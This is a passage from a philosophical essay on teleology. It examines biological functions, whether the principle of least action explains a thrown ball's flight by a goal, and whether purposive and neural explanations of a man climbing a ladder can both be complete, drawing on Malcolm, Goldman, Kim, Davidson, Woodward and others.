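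Another objection is that a part's history is not causally active now. In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter describe an argument against the existence of functions. It assumes that any function would have to exist at present and be causally active. Hearts that beat a million years ago pump no blood today, and two hearts that are alike in every present respect will pump the same way, whatever their histories.

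A defender of the historical account can agree with this. A cut made years ago explains why a person has a scar, and makes it a scar instead of a birthmark, but the skin is stiff because of the tissue there now. Similarly, past pumping explains why hearts exist, but the blood moves because of the muscle working now. This answers the objection, but it also means that if a function is a fact about ancestors, it cannot be what makes this heart contract now.

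### Functions of parts and goals of organisms

A stag's antlers and a doorstop each have a function but no goal. When a behaviour has both, the two can differ. Wright's example was plankton that move up and down in the water each day, which keeps the light around them fairly constant. We could confirm this goal with artificial lamps. Wright took the function to be a steady oxygen supply, whereas Okasha thinks it is more likely something like avoiding predators. In either case, the plankton respond to light, but selection favoured the response because of something associated with light.

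Mayr used Pittendrigh's word "teleonomic" for processes that have an endpoint and follow an evolved program, such as a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched. The program exists before the process starts, like the dial setting on a thermostat. Mayr thought negative feedback only made such a process more precise. Okasha doubts that genes contain a program in this sense, because their activity depends heavily on their surroundings. He thinks an inner representation of the endpoint is more promising, but he is unsure whether it would cover cases such as a tadpole's growth into a frog.

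Okasha also argues that we may treat a whole organism as if it were pursuing a goal only if its parts evolved to serve the same end, which he calls unity of purpose. Some male fruit flies carry genes on the X chromosome that prevent them from producing any sperm with a Y chromosome. The flies produce far fewer sperm as a result, but the genes spread because they benefit the X chromosome. A biologist can explain this trait by selection, but not by asking what the fly gains from it. Most organisms suppress such conflicts between their parts well enough that describing them as having goals picks out a real pattern, even if the description is metaphorical.

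Some philosophers think this grants too little to organisms. They take up Hegel's claim that teleology is the truth of mechanism, which one can read to mean that the organisation of the whole makes something a part of a mechanism. If we took a lever apart and built a ramp from the same pieces, for example, the plank would have a different role. Cummins's critics object that he makes a part's role depend on the investigator's interests, and Millikan's critics object that she makes it depend on the past, whereas a living thing determines its parts' roles by maintaining itself. Denis Walsh goes further and treats the agency of organisms as a basic notion in biology, which can explain things without first being explained mechanistically.

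The argument about parts does not show that mechanisms need purposes. Every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon, but that phenomenon can be a heart attack, which is nobody's goal. Self-maintenance is a better reason to distinguish organisms from levers, because an organism's parts help keep one another in existence. Yet each step of that process has an ordinary cause. The heart pumps blood, the blood carries oxygen to the heart muscle, and the muscle uses the oxygen to contract again.

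## One motion explained by forces and by least action

Physicists can derive the path of a thrown ball from the force of gravity. They can also derive it from the principle of least action, which seems to depend on where the ball ends up, and they can prove that the two derivations agree. The ball has neither the evolutionary history of a heart nor the feedback loop of a thermostat. Since we already know that both derivations are correct, which we had to ask about the explanations of hearts and thermostats, we can ask whether the least-action derivation explains the ball's motion by a purpose.

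### The flight of a ball

The derivation that refers to the destination compares whole paths by a quantity called the action. The action is the ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy at each moment, added up over the whole time. The kinetic energy is half the ball's mass times the square of its speed, and the potential energy near the ground is its weight times its height.

According to the principle of least action, a system that moves between two given positions in a given time takes a path whose action is stationary. This means that a slight change to the path leaves the action the same, to a first approximation. Height is stationary in this sense at the bottom of a valley, where a small step in any direction hardly changes it. Height is also stationary at the top of a mountain pass, which is not a minimum, so the principle does not strictly require the least action, despite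 its name.

Richard Feynman recalls in *A special lecture* that his high-school physics teacher introduced him to the principle with a thrown object. Suppose someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and catches it at the same height 2 seconds later. Ignore the air, and let gravity accelerate the ball downwards at 10 metres per second per second. To find out how high the ball went, we can try paths of the form

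y = a × t × (2 − t),

where y is the height in metres above the hand after t seconds. Every such path starts and ends in the hand, and a is the height at the top. The velocity is 2a(1 − t), so the kinetic energy is 2a²(1 − t)², which adds up to 4a²/3 over the two seconds. The potential energy is 10a × t(2 − t), which adds up to 40a/3. The action is therefore

(4a² − 40a)/3.

The action is lowest at a = 5 metres, where it is −33.3 joule-seconds. Heights of 4 metres and 6 metres both give −32. The action would be 0 if the ball never left the hand, and also if it rose 10 metres. Going higher increases the potential energy, which lowers the action, but the ball must also move faster to be back in 2 seconds, which raises the action. At 5 metres, these two effects of a small change in height cancel.

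Newton's second law gives the same height without comparing any paths. A force of 10 newtons pulls the 1 kg ball down, so its downward acceleration is 10 m/s². On the trial paths, the downward acceleration is 2a, so a must be 5.

These trial paths all have the same shape, whereas the principle allows any shape. For example, a ball that somehow rose at a steady 5 metres per second and came down at the same speed would also reach 5 metres, but its action would be −25. We can check all the other shapes at once. Let d be any departure from a path that is zero at the throw and at the catch. It changes the action by

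−∫(y″ + 10) d dt + ½∫(d′)² dt,

where y″ is the upward acceleration on the original path and d′ is the rate at which the departure changes. For small departures the first term matters most. It is zero for every departure only if y″ is −10 at every moment, which is Newton's law for this ball. The second term is never negative, so the 5-metre flight has the least action of all.

### Why the derivations agree for other systems

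Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange developed the general form of this argument in the eighteenth century. Write L for the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The action of a path is stationary if the path satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equation at every moment:

d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x.

The left side is the rate of change of ∂L/∂v, which measures how L varies with the velocity v. The right side measures how L varies with the position x. For a particle with an ordinary potential energy, the left side is its mass times its acceleration and the right side is the force on it, so the equation is Newton's second law.

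In this form, the principle of least action covers only forces that come from a potential energy, which excludes air resistance. Smart and Thébault (2015), in *Dispositions and the principle of least action revisited*, add that rigorously proving it equivalent to the force account requires further formal conditions.

The least-action condition on the ball's whole path amounts to a rule for each instant. If we could replace a short stretch of the path with one of lower action, the whole path would have a lower action too, so each stretch, however short, must have the least action between its own end points. Over a very short stretch, the only thing that matters about the potential energy is how steeply it changes with position, which is the force.

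The two derivations usually start from different information. Given the ball's position and speed at launch, Newton's law predicts the rest of the flight. The principle of least action needs the time and place of both the throw and the catch, and it gives the path between them.

### Nature's budget

The idea that nature economises came into modern physics through optics. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat showed that light passing from air into water bends as if it took the quickest route. Light travels more slowly in water, so the quickest route stays in the air for longer than a straight line would. Descartes had already derived the law of refraction from an analogy with colliding balls, but Leibniz thought Fermat's explanation was better. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a passage in which Leibniz held that every fact has two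 explanations, one by the efficient causes that produce it and the other by what he called "a kingdom of wisdom or final causes".

Pierre Maupertuis extended this idea from light to mechanics in the 1740s. His version of the action was mass times speed times distance, added up along the path. He called it the true expense of nature and took its smallness as evidence of a wise creator. As Veldman (2023) recounts in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, the mathematics soon raised a problem for this reading. An expense needs a zero that means nothing was spent, but Euler observed that the action has no natural zero. The modern action has none either. If we measure the ball's height from a floor 1 metre below the hand, the action of every path falls by 20. The best path is still the one that rises 5 metres, but its action is now −53.3, so neither figure measures an expense.

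Maupertuis's argument also required nature to use as little action as possible, but light reflecting from a curved mirror does not always do so. In a round room 10 metres across with a mirrored wall, a lamp at one side and an observer directly opposite, light can reach the observer by reflecting once, halfway along the wall between them, a route of 14.1 metres. A reflection a third of the way along would make the route only 13.7 metres, but light does not reflect to the observer from there. Maupertuis's critics d'Alembert and d'Arcy raised the concave mirror as an objection to him.

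Veldman argues that this example alone did not refute Maupertuis, because he could have said that nature only tends towards a minimum. But Maupertuis also claimed that a single principle governed everything, and in practice he used different versions of it for moving bodies, colliding bodies and bodies at rest. According to Veldman, these problems together led physicists to keep the mathematics but give up the idea that nature uses as little action as possible. Lagrange came to describe the principle as "a simple and general result of the laws of mechanics".

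Some physicists took a less modest view. In the twentieth century, Max Planck thought that the principle of least action came closer than any other law to the ideal aim of theoretical research. Feynman revived the old puzzle for light, asking, "Does it smell the nearby paths, and check them against each other?"

### The catch is not the ball's goal

Gray and Taylor (2007) make a more exact objection to the idea of economy in *When action is not least*. They show that for a particle moving along a line, the action is least over short enough times but, in many systems, not over longer ones. The action is never a true maximum, because adding wiggles to a path can always raise it. They point out that Lagrange got this wrong, and that they had made the same mistake in earlier work.

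A 1 kg mass on a frictionless table is attached to a spring that pulls it back with a force of 1 newton for each metre of stretch. When set swinging, the mass takes about 6.3 seconds per swing. If it instead sits still at its resting point for that long, its action is 0. Moving 1 metre out and back in a single smooth arch in the same time would give an action of −1.2, and making three such arches on alternating sides would give 2.0. The mass sits still even though a path with lower action connects the same two end points. Svetitsky (2002) obtains the same result for a swinging mass and finds that the action stops being a minimum after half a swing.

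We supply the end point of the path, which is a problem for a defender of teleology who drops the idea of economy but still says that the principle explains the flight by where it ends. We could have picked the moment 1.5 seconds after the throw, when the ball is 3.75 metres up on its way down, and calculated the same path as far as that point, but nobody would conclude that the ball was aiming for 3.75 metres. Glick (2023) makes a similar point in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, arguing that both ends of the path are premises and that we explain the route between them. In the thermostat example, by contrast, the warm room was supposed to explain why the heating came on at all.

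We can also disturb the ball, as an experimenter disturbs a thermostat by opening a window. Suppose a gust at the top of the flight gives the ball an upward speed of 2 metres per second. Two seconds after the throw it is still 2 metres above the hand, and it reaches the hand about 0.2 seconds late. Nothing in the ball or in gravity corrects the delay. The principle still holds after the gust, because the ball's new path has the least action between the top and the late catch. Since the principle holds for any end point the ball reaches, it gives no reason to call one of them the ball's goal.

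Perhaps the goal is stationary action itself. Glick is open to calling a constraint on a whole path teleological, but he notes that it would be an unusual goal, since it is a feature of the entire motion and not a later state. The ball also cannot miss this goal while the laws of mechanics hold. A gust of wind only changes which path satisfies the principle, whereas an open window can keep a heater from reaching its target temperature.

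### Which derivation explains the other

Philosophers have more recently argued about whether the principle explains the laws of motion or follows from them. Katzav (2004), in *Dispositions and the Principle of Least Action*, set final causes aside and used the principle against dispositionalism, the view that objects' dispositions, such as salt's tendency to dissolve in water, ultimately explain events. Katzav argued that the principle explains why objects have their laws of motion, and hence their dispositions, because an extreme value doesn't look like an accident and one quantity covers systems of any complexity. He also argued that the principle compares paths the same object could have taken, whereas on many versions of dispositionalism an object's nature allows it only one.

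Ellis (2005), in *Katzav on the limitations of dispositionalism*, replied that obeying the principle of least action is part of what it is to be a physical system. Smart and Thébault found this rather ad hoc. Their simpler answer to the point about possible paths was that we need only be able to describe the other paths without contradiction. This seems right for the ball, since we can calculate an action for a 4-metre flight without supposing that a ball thrown at 10 metres per second might have stopped at 4 metres.

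Katzav knew that physicists can derive the principle of least action and the laws of motion from each other. He held that the principle explains the laws and not the reverse, because physicists typically derive the laws from the principle. Smart and Thébault objected that the most convenient order of calculation does not show what depends on what in nature. The order also varies. David Hilbert reached the equations of general relativity largely through an action principle, while Einstein reached them by another route. Smart and Thébault have the better argument on this point, but it does not show that dispositions come first either. As with the building and its shadow, being able to deduce one thing from another does not settle which explains which.

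Quantum theory may settle the direction. In Feynman's formulation, every path between two points contributes a small arrow, whose angle is the path's action divided by a tiny constant. Physicists add the arrows to find the probability of arriving. Where neighbouring paths differ in action, their arrows point in all directions and cancel, but near a path of stationary action they line up. For our ball, the arrows stay roughly aligned only for paths that peak within about a hundredth of a proton's width of 5 metres. Glick reports Ben-Menahem's claim in *Causation in science* (2018) that this explanation of the principle "completely defeats the teleological interpretation".

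Glick objects that quantum theory had to agree with the principle for objects like balls, since the principle was already known to work there, and that this agreement alone doesn't show which of the two explains the other. The many paths may also be only a device for calculating, in which case they are not a mechanism that could replace a purpose. These are fair objections to Ben-Menahem's argument, but they don't restore purpose as an explanation, because the gust and the arbitrary end point count against a goal whether or not the quantum paths are real.

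Glick compares the least-action principle to the conservation of energy, which limits how any system can develop but is not a cause of what happens in it. Einstein's relativity changed Newton's law of motion, but a version of the least-action principle survived. If Glick is right, some explanations are neither mechanistic nor teleological. The least-action derivation would then help us understand the ball's flight without citing either an earlier state that produced it or a purpose it served.

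### How easily a motion becomes an optimum

Stephen Wolfram remarks in his historical note *Teleology* that whenever a physical system satisfies an implicit equation, we can view that constraint as a kind of purpose. We can do this for any law of motion by measuring how far a trial path breaks the law at each moment, squaring the results, and adding them up to give the path a score. A path that obeys the law scores 0 and every other path scores more, so the actual motion minimises the score. For the ball, trial heights of 4 and 6 metres each score 8, and 5 metres scores 0.

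This recipe is trivial because we must know the law before we can write down the score. The principle of least action is more informative, since we can calculate the action without knowing the law of motion, and the same method works for balls, springs and planets. Physicists value that generality, but neither the generality of the principle nor the usefulness of the action makes its minimum a goal.

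The ball's flight therefore has two correct derivations, and neither shows that the ball has a goal or purpose. Similarly, we can write a score that the unheated room minimises as it drifts to the outside temperature, but this doesn't show that the room has a goal. If someone lights a candle in it, nothing in the room adjusts to remove the extra heat.

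## Whether one event can have two complete explanations

People clearly have purposes, whether or not hearts and thrown balls do. A man may climb a ladder to fetch his hat, for example. But his legs also move because nerves stimulate the muscles, and the nerves fire because of earlier events in his brain. If those events are enough to make him climb, it is hard to see what his purpose adds to the explanation.

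### The man on the ladder

Norman Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, argued that a complete mechanistic explanation of behaviour would leave purpose with nothing to explain. He imagined a finished theory of the nervous system that explains and predicts every movement of the human body, except those caused by an outside force, such as someone lifting your arm. In this theory, the body is a causal system as complete as a petrol engine, and the explanations include no desires or intentions. Nobody has such a theory, but Malcolm wanted to know what would follow if one were true.

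In his example the wind has blown a man's hat onto a roof, and the man climbs a ladder to get it back. The argument has five steps:

1. The man's neural states, together with the laws of the nervous system, are sufficient for all his movements on the ladder.
2. If they are sufficient, he would have moved in exactly the same way without any intention to fetch his hat.
3. An intention explains a movement only if the man would not have made the movement without it.
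4. Therefore his intention does not explain his movements.
5. The theory covers all the movements people make for themselves, so no intention ever explains one.

Malcolm then concluded that if intentions never affected what people do, people would not have any. Asserting something is an intentional act, so nobody could assert that the neural theory is true without providing a counterexample to it. He granted that the absurdity of asserting the theory does not make it false. In a postscript, he also admitted that he did not believe he had proved that one sequence of movements cannot have both explanations.

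Malcolm's example of a door shows why the argument is tempting. A man turns the knob and the door opens, but we then discover that a hidden electric mechanism opened it at that moment and that turning the knob made no difference. The man therefore did not open the door. If another hidden mechanism turned the knob, he did not turn the knob either. Malcolm thought a complete neural theory similarly threatened the claim that the man moved his hand. But the electric mechanism would have opened the door even if the man had kept his hands in his pockets, and it is not obvious that his nervous system would have moved his hand without his intending to move it.

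### What wanting has to do with acting

Malcolm also relied on a premise he shared with Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the 1943 paper on feedback). Both held that the link between intention and action is conceptual, so it follows from what the words mean. Suppose a man wants his hat and believes he has to climb a ladder to get it. The ladder is there, he isn't afraid of heights, he doesn't suspect that someone will take the ladder away while he is on the roof, and nothing else stands in his way. If he still stays on the ground, we say that he did not really want the hat, not that we have found an exception to a law of psychology. A law connecting a brain state to a movement is not conceptual in this way, because we can conceive of the brain state occurring and a man's arm staying where it is, even if nothing holds it down.

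Malcolm inferred that neural laws could never be more basic than this principle about wanting and acting. For comparison, he supposed that going without food makes people hungry only because it starves their cells. The rule about food would then depend on the law about cells, and would fail whenever a person went without food but the cells did not starve. The principle is a truth about meaning, so it cannot fail. It therefore cannot depend on a law of nature in this way, and no discovery about the brain could refute it. A complete neural theory could only show that the principle applies to nobody, because nobody has the wants and beliefs it mentions.

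The commentary *Malcolm's Argument* reconstructs Malcolm as inferring directly from the claim that neural laws cannot be more basic than the principle that no behaviour can have both kinds of explanation. This does not follow, because two claims can both be true even if neither is the basis of the other.

The conceptual link does not rule out wants as causes, either. Some philosophers have argued that it does. *Functional Explanations* (2014) presents a version of the argument that appeals to Hume. Causes and effects have only a contingent connection, so if wanting and acting have a conceptual one, wanting is not a cause. Malcolm regarded this as a stipulation about the word "cause", since people naturally say that wanting a hat caused someone to climb a ladder. It is also true by definition that a lethal dose of poison kills whoever takes it unless something such as an antidote intervenes,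 but chemists can still explain how the arsenic in a particular cup killed a particular person. Similarly, the meaning of "want" does not specify what in this man's brain made him climb the ladder.

Malcolm's case for exclusion therefore depends on the claim that the man would have climbed even without the intention.

### Whether he would have climbed anyway

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued against this claim in 1969. He agreed with Malcolm that a desire causes behaviour only if the behaviour would not have occurred without it, leaving aside cases in which a backup cause would have produced the same behaviour. But he denied that a neural state sufficient for the behaviour makes the desire unnecessary.

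Call the man's neural state N and his desire for the hat D. Suppose a law of nature ties them together, so that a person is in N when and only when he has D. Williamson (1988), in *Mechanism and Rationality*, reports that Goldman calls such pairs "simultaneous nomic equivalents". If the man had lacked D, then by this law he would also have lacked N, so N would not have moved him up the ladder. So although N is sufficient for the climb, he would not have climbed without D.

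Malcolm mistakenly treated "N was enough" as if it meant "N would have been there anyway". The current that reaches a boiler is enough to start it, but if the thermostat's metal strip had not bent, there would have been no current and the boiler would not have started.

Goldman's law is a strong assumption, because two people who want their hats back probably do not share an exact brain state. In *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds*, Long (1979) assumes only that this man's wanting his hat corresponded on this occasion to some configuration of his brain. If he had not wanted the hat, certain crucial neural events would not have happened, and his arms and legs would not have moved as they did.

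Malcolm had considered a related reply, that the intention is the neural state, so removing the intention removes the cause of the movements. He rejected this identity claim as meaningless. To confirm it, we would have to find the intention in the man's brain, and he thought that nothing could count as finding it there. We could decide to say that an intention is wherever the matching neural process is, but then we would be deciding that the two are identical rather than discovering it. The reply might instead identify the event of having the intention with the event of being in the neural state. Malcolm answered that nobody could explain how two such different properties could be one property rather than two that always occur together. Goldman can accept all this, because his reply only requires that they always occur together.

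Williamson argues that this is not enough to make the desire a cause. He imagines a law that all oranges, and only oranges, have five pips, and another that only oranges can cure a certain disease. Nothing without five pips could then cure the disease, but the cure might be due entirely to the fruit's chemistry and not to the pips. Goldman has not shown that the man's desire contributes any more to his climbing than the pips do to the cure.

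Malcolm argued that because the neural state is sufficient for the behaviour, the intention is irrelevant. Goldman showed that this inference is invalid, and the example of the oranges does not change that. But anyone who claims that purposes explain behaviour still has to explain why a desire is not like the pip in that example.

Another of Malcolm's examples helps show when a mechanistic explanation rules out a purposive one. A boy runs after a ball while a technician controls his movements by altering the states of his nervous system. It would be wrong to say that the boy runs to get the ball, because he would have run wherever the technician sent him even if the ball had rolled the other way. When nobody interferes, light from the ball affects the boy's eyes and brain, so the neural events change when the ball changes direction. A complete neural explanation of his running would then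 include that fact, and it would not show that he ran without a purpose.

Long draws a similar distinction. A complete physical explanation of an earthquake rules out an angry god as the cause, because the god would be a rival cause acting on the earth from outside. Likewise, finding that a man's own nerves moved his right hand rules out that he pushed it with his left. Long thinks the man's intention would be a rival cause only if intentions were non-physical forces acting directly on nerves.

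### Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion

Jaegwon Kim reopened the dispute between Malcolm and Goldman in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1989). He thought Goldman had not explained how a desire and a neural state are related when each is supposed to be sufficient for the same climb. His principle is that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation.

McIntyre (2002), in *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion*, notes that Kim declined to define "complete" and "independent" and used particular cases to clarify them. Roughly, a complete explanation cites a sufficient cause, and two explanations are independent if neither cause depends on the other for its existence or influence.

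Kim considered the ways the desire D and the neural state N could both explain the climb. If D is the same thing as N, the two explanations cite one cause. If D is distinct from N but depends on it, the explanation that cites D is not independent. If the climb needed both, as a fire needs both a spark and oxygen, neither explanation is complete. If D and N are links in one causal chain, they are not independent. The remaining possibility is that they are separate causes, either of which would have been enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of a house that burns down because a lit match falls into the garbage just as lightning strikes. Such a coincidence can happen now and then, but it would be incredible if one lay behind everything people did on purpose.

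Kim's conclusion is milder than Malcolm's. As he summarises it in *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (1990), the Spanish version of the paper, the same behaviour can have both a purposive and a mechanistic explanation, but at least one of them will depend on the other or be incomplete.

The principle alone doesn't determine which explanation to reject. It counts against purposes only if we also assume that the physical explanation is complete on its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two arguments for this assumption. One is that energy and momentum are conserved, which seems to rule out a non-physical push. The other is that neuroscientists keep finding the neural processes behind behaviour.

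Kim accepted the principle mainly because of a view he called explanatory realism, which holds that an explanation is correct because it reports a relation that exists in the world, usually that of cause to effect. If an event has only one sufficient cause, there is only one such relation to report. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes him as holding that the principle is plausible on any model of explanation that doesn't treat explanations as fictions or mere instruments. He also appealed to simplicity, calling a second complete explanation "excess baggage".

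McIntyre objects that we explain events under descriptions, and that one relation in the world can be described in many ways. If we accepted only the most basic descriptions, we might leave out what we wanted to explain. A list of muscle contractions, for example, does not mention a hat. Kim can reply that he allows any number of descriptions and is asking whether the second one describes anything new. If it does not, we have one explanation in two vocabularies, as the reductionist believes.

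How we count explanations matters here. Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, follows the common practice of counting them by meaning. Socrates knew that he drank the poison because he wanted to honour the laws, but he knew nothing about the neurons involved. He therefore had one explanation and lacked the other, even if both cite the same event in his brain. If we count this way, an action can easily have two complete explanations, as long as they are not independent.

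Kim once allowed that a pain causes fear because the pain depends on a brain state that causes the fear, but he later became stricter. In a 2005 passage that Moore quotes, Kim called his earlier idea "an empty verbal ploy", because the brain state alone causes the fear. Moore extends the stricter rule to explanations, so that a complete physical explanation makes even a dependent mental one unnecessary. He thinks this hurts the reductionist most, because if a desire is nothing more than a neural state, citing the desire adds nothing to an explanation that already cites the neural state.

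Kim thought desires could be kept as causes by reducing them to neural states. We would define a desire by its typical causes and effects, then identify it in each case with the neural state that plays that role. People who reject this reduction have to show that a purpose can explain an event even though something else was sufficient for it. A purpose that depends on a mechanism is compatible with Kim's 1989 principle, but not with his later view.

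Giving the two explanations different things to explain does not seem to avoid the problem. On this reply, the neurons explain why the man's legs moved, and his intention explains why he performed the action of climbing. But he could not have climbed without moving his legs, so whatever was sufficient for the movements seems to settle whether he went up. Mayr's similar reply, that the explanations answer different questions, has a similar weakness. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, examine the standard versions of the reply and find none entirely successful. They think Kim's position has a different problem, because he can keep his principle only if he gives up his long opposition to non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend on physical ones without being reducible to them.

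### Davidson's reasons as causes

A student asks a question, wanting both to impress the teacher and to know the answer. Either wish would justify asking, but he may have asked only because he wanted to know. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that this "because" must be causal. On his account, the reason the student acted on is the one that caused him to ask.

In the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) says he accepted that we do not need laws to explain actions by reasons, whereas explanations in the natural sciences essentially involve them. But he also believed that wherever one event causes another, some strict law covers them, and that no strict laws connect events described in psychological terms. A desire that causes an action must therefore have a physical description to which a strict law applies. Davidson concluded that each mental event that causes something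 physical is itself a physical event, a view he called anomalous monism.

On this view, the two explanations of the climb cite one cause under two descriptions, so they do not compete. The view also offers an answer to Malcolm's complaint about properties. Davidson only has to say that this man's wanting his hat on this afternoon was an event in his brain, not that wanting a hat and being in a certain neural state are the same property. Someone else's wanting a hat might be a different kind of physical event.

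According to *Kim, Jaegwon (1934–)*, Kim answered that Davidson's account made it causally irrelevant that the event was mental. Fred Dretske's example of a soprano illustrates the objection. She sings a high note and a glass shatters, but it would have shattered even if her words had meant something else, or nothing. If strict physical laws cover the event in the man's brain, perhaps it moved his legs only because of its physical properties, and the fact that it was a desire for a hat mattered no more than the meaning of the soprano's words.

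Davidson replied that causation relates events, however we describe them, so it makes no sense to ask which properties did the causing. That is hard to believe about the soprano, because we can test whether the meaning of her words matters. If she sang the same note to different words, the effect would be the same. A similar test shows that what the man wants does matter. If he had wanted the kite in the tree and not the hat on the roof, he would have taken his ladder to the tree.

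This suggests a better reply to Kim than Davidson's, which is to ask what the event would have depended on if things had been different. Several philosophers have tried to make that question precise.

### Causes of the right size

In a 1992 paper, the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's redness explains the peck better than its specific shade does, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Yet Malcolm's reasoning would imply that the redness was irrelevant, since being scarlet was sufficient for the peck.

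Red and scarlet do not compete, since being scarlet is one way of being red. Yablo held that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including what the effect required and leaving out what it did not. The pigeon pecks at red triangles of any shade but ignores blue ones, so "scarlet" is too specific and "coloured" is too general. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet things, "scarlet" would be right and "red" would be too general. Yablo thought a desire is related to its neural state roughly as red is to scarlet. The neural state is one way of wanting the hat, and the man would still have climbed if slightly different neurons had fired and he had wanted it just as much.

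A defender of Kim could resist this in two ways. First, the comparison may be poor, because anyone who understands the word "scarlet" knows that scarlet things are red, whereas a person could read a full description of some neurons without seeing that it describes someone who wants a hat. Second, Kim held that each time a higher-level property occurs, it has only the causal powers of the state that realises it. The pigeon's eye responded to light from a scarlet surface, and the surface's redness had no additional effect. On this view, proportionality helps us choose the best description of a cause but does not identify another cause.

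### Changing the desire and watching the behaviour

According to James Woodward's theory of causation, X causes Y, roughly, if some intervention that changes X, and could affect Y only through X, would change Y. If we convinced the man that the hat on the roof belongs to someone else, he would stop wanting to fetch it and would not climb. His desire to fetch the hat therefore counts as a cause of his climbing under Woodward's theory.

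A critic may object that we have also changed his brain, and that to find out what the desire contributes, we should change it while holding his neural state fixed. Woodward answers that this experiment is impossible if the neural state fixes the desire, and that we should not demand it. The alarm in a lift goes off when the passengers' total weight is too great. Nobody can change the total weight while holding each passenger's weight fixed, but this does not show that the total weight has no effect on the alarm. We must hold fixed only separate influences, such as a friend who is about to fetch the hat for him.

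Christian List and Peter Menzies put a similar idea into an exact form in 2009. They said that one fact makes the difference to another if two conditions hold:

- if the first fact were to hold, so would the second;
- if the first fact did not hold, neither would the second.

The triangle's being red satisfies both conditions. Its being scarlet fails the second, because if the triangle had not been scarlet, it might well have been some other red, and the pigeon would still have pecked. So it is the triangle's redness that makes the difference. In this case the higher-level fact excludes the lower-level one, which is the reverse of what Malcolm feared.

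Whether this happens with the man depends on how his brain works. Suppose that if he had not been in the exact state N, he would have been in a slightly different state that also amounted to wanting his hat. He would still have climbed, so the desire makes the difference and N does not. Suppose instead that the slightest departure from N would have removed the desire and stopped him. Then both N and the desire make the difference, and neither excludes the other. List and Menzies concluded that an exclusion principle about difference-making is true of some systems and false of others, and that we have to investigate to find out which.

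The answer also depends on how precisely we describe the effect. An ordinary thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the boiler on when the room is at 19. It would also have done so at 18.5, so the fact that made the difference is that the room was below 20. The heater that varies its output warms the room by 0.9 degrees an hour at 19, but would warm it by 1.35 at 18.5, so the exact temperature explains why the rate is exactly 0.9. Similarly, the man's desire may explain why he went up the ladder, while only his exact neural state explains every twitch of his calves.

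In 2005 Kim objected that dependence of this kind is not enough. When we say that a man's desire caused him to climb, we mean that it brought about the movement, not merely that he would not have moved without it. Williamson raises the same worry with the example of a man's shadow, which moves whenever he does but does not help him lift anything.

Woodward's test distinguishes a desire from a shadow, however. Moving a lamp changes a man's shadow without moving his body, whereas changing his desire changes what he does. Kim must therefore say that a desire might pass every test we could carry out and still not produce the action. The demand that a cause "produce" its effect is coherent, but it is hard to see what evidence could show whether anything meets it. Barry Loewer has argued that fundamental physics doesn't contain causes that produce their effects in Kim's sense. If he is right, the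 demand would rule out neurons as causes along with desires.

This seems to me the best answer to the stricter version of Kim's view, although it doesn't conflict with the principle he stated in 1989.

The desire still depends on the neural state, but it explains which other states would have led to the same climb. We can't learn that from the exact neural state alone.

### Whether the goal explains the means

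Showing that redness can be a cause does not show that goals can explain, because redness is not a goal. Denis Walsh, who treats the agency of organisms as a basic notion, argued in 2012 that goals can explain. Woodward calls a relation invariant if it continues to hold while we change the things it relates. Walsh claims that a system's goal and the means it uses have their own invariant relation. Mechanisms explain how the means bring about the goal, and the goal explains why the system uses those means.

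The heater gives a simple example. Once the room has settled, the heat it supplies, in degrees an hour, is

0.09 × (set point − outside temperature).

The rule covers both the extra heat the room gets in a frost and a change of goal. When it is 10 degrees outside, turning the dial from 20 to 22 raises the heat from 0.9 to 1.08. We can work out the heat from the goal and the outside temperature, without following the room's temperature from minute to minute.

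Kim's defenders can reply that the rule holds only because of how fast the walls leak heat and how strongly the heater responds to the gap, and that the goal enters the rule only as the position of the dial. On this view, the explanation that cites the goal depends on the mechanism, which Kim's original principle allows, but it identifies no relation that exists over and above the mechanism.

The thrown ball raises another problem. It must leave the hand at 10 metres per second to return after 2 seconds, and at 15 metres per second to return after 3. The means varies with the end here too, but returning is not the ball's goal. Walsh therefore needs to require that the system itself changes what it does when its goal or circumstances change. As the gust of wind showed, the heater does this and the ball does not. With this requirement, though, the relation looks very much like feedback, which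 already has a causal explanation.

Walsh has a stronger case with organisms. If an experimenter separates the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, each can grow into a whole, smaller larva. Nobody has found a part of the embryo that sets this goal the way a dial sets a target. A complete account of one embryo's chemistry would explain how that embryo developed, but it might not show that a divided embryo would have reached the same form by a different route. Biologists convey this when they say that development is directed at that form. The goal could still depend on the chemistry, but if we could describe only one route at a time, we would miss the fact that different routes lead to the same form.

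### Sehon's purposes without causes

In a 2005 book, Scott Sehon argues that explanations of action are not causal. "He climbed in order to fetch his hat" means that he directed his behaviour at getting the hat, and Sehon holds that we cannot reduce this to a fact about what caused the behaviour. We identify someone's goal by looking for the one that makes the best sense of what he did, given his circumstances and beliefs. If the hat had landed in the hedge, for instance, he would have gone to the hedge.

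Sehon must then answer Davidson's question about which reason a person acted on. Stewart Goetz, in an essay on the Internet Infidels website, illustrates the question with an example from Carl Ginet. A woman urgently needs her glasses, which are in a room where someone is asleep. Part of her would like to wake the sleeper for company, but she knows that the sleeper needs rest. Suppose she goes in for her glasses. Davidson would say that her need for the glasses caused her to go in and that her wish for company did not. Sehon would say that she directed her behaviour at getting the glasses. We might see this from her tiptoeing and from the fact that she would have gone to the kitchen if she had left them there.

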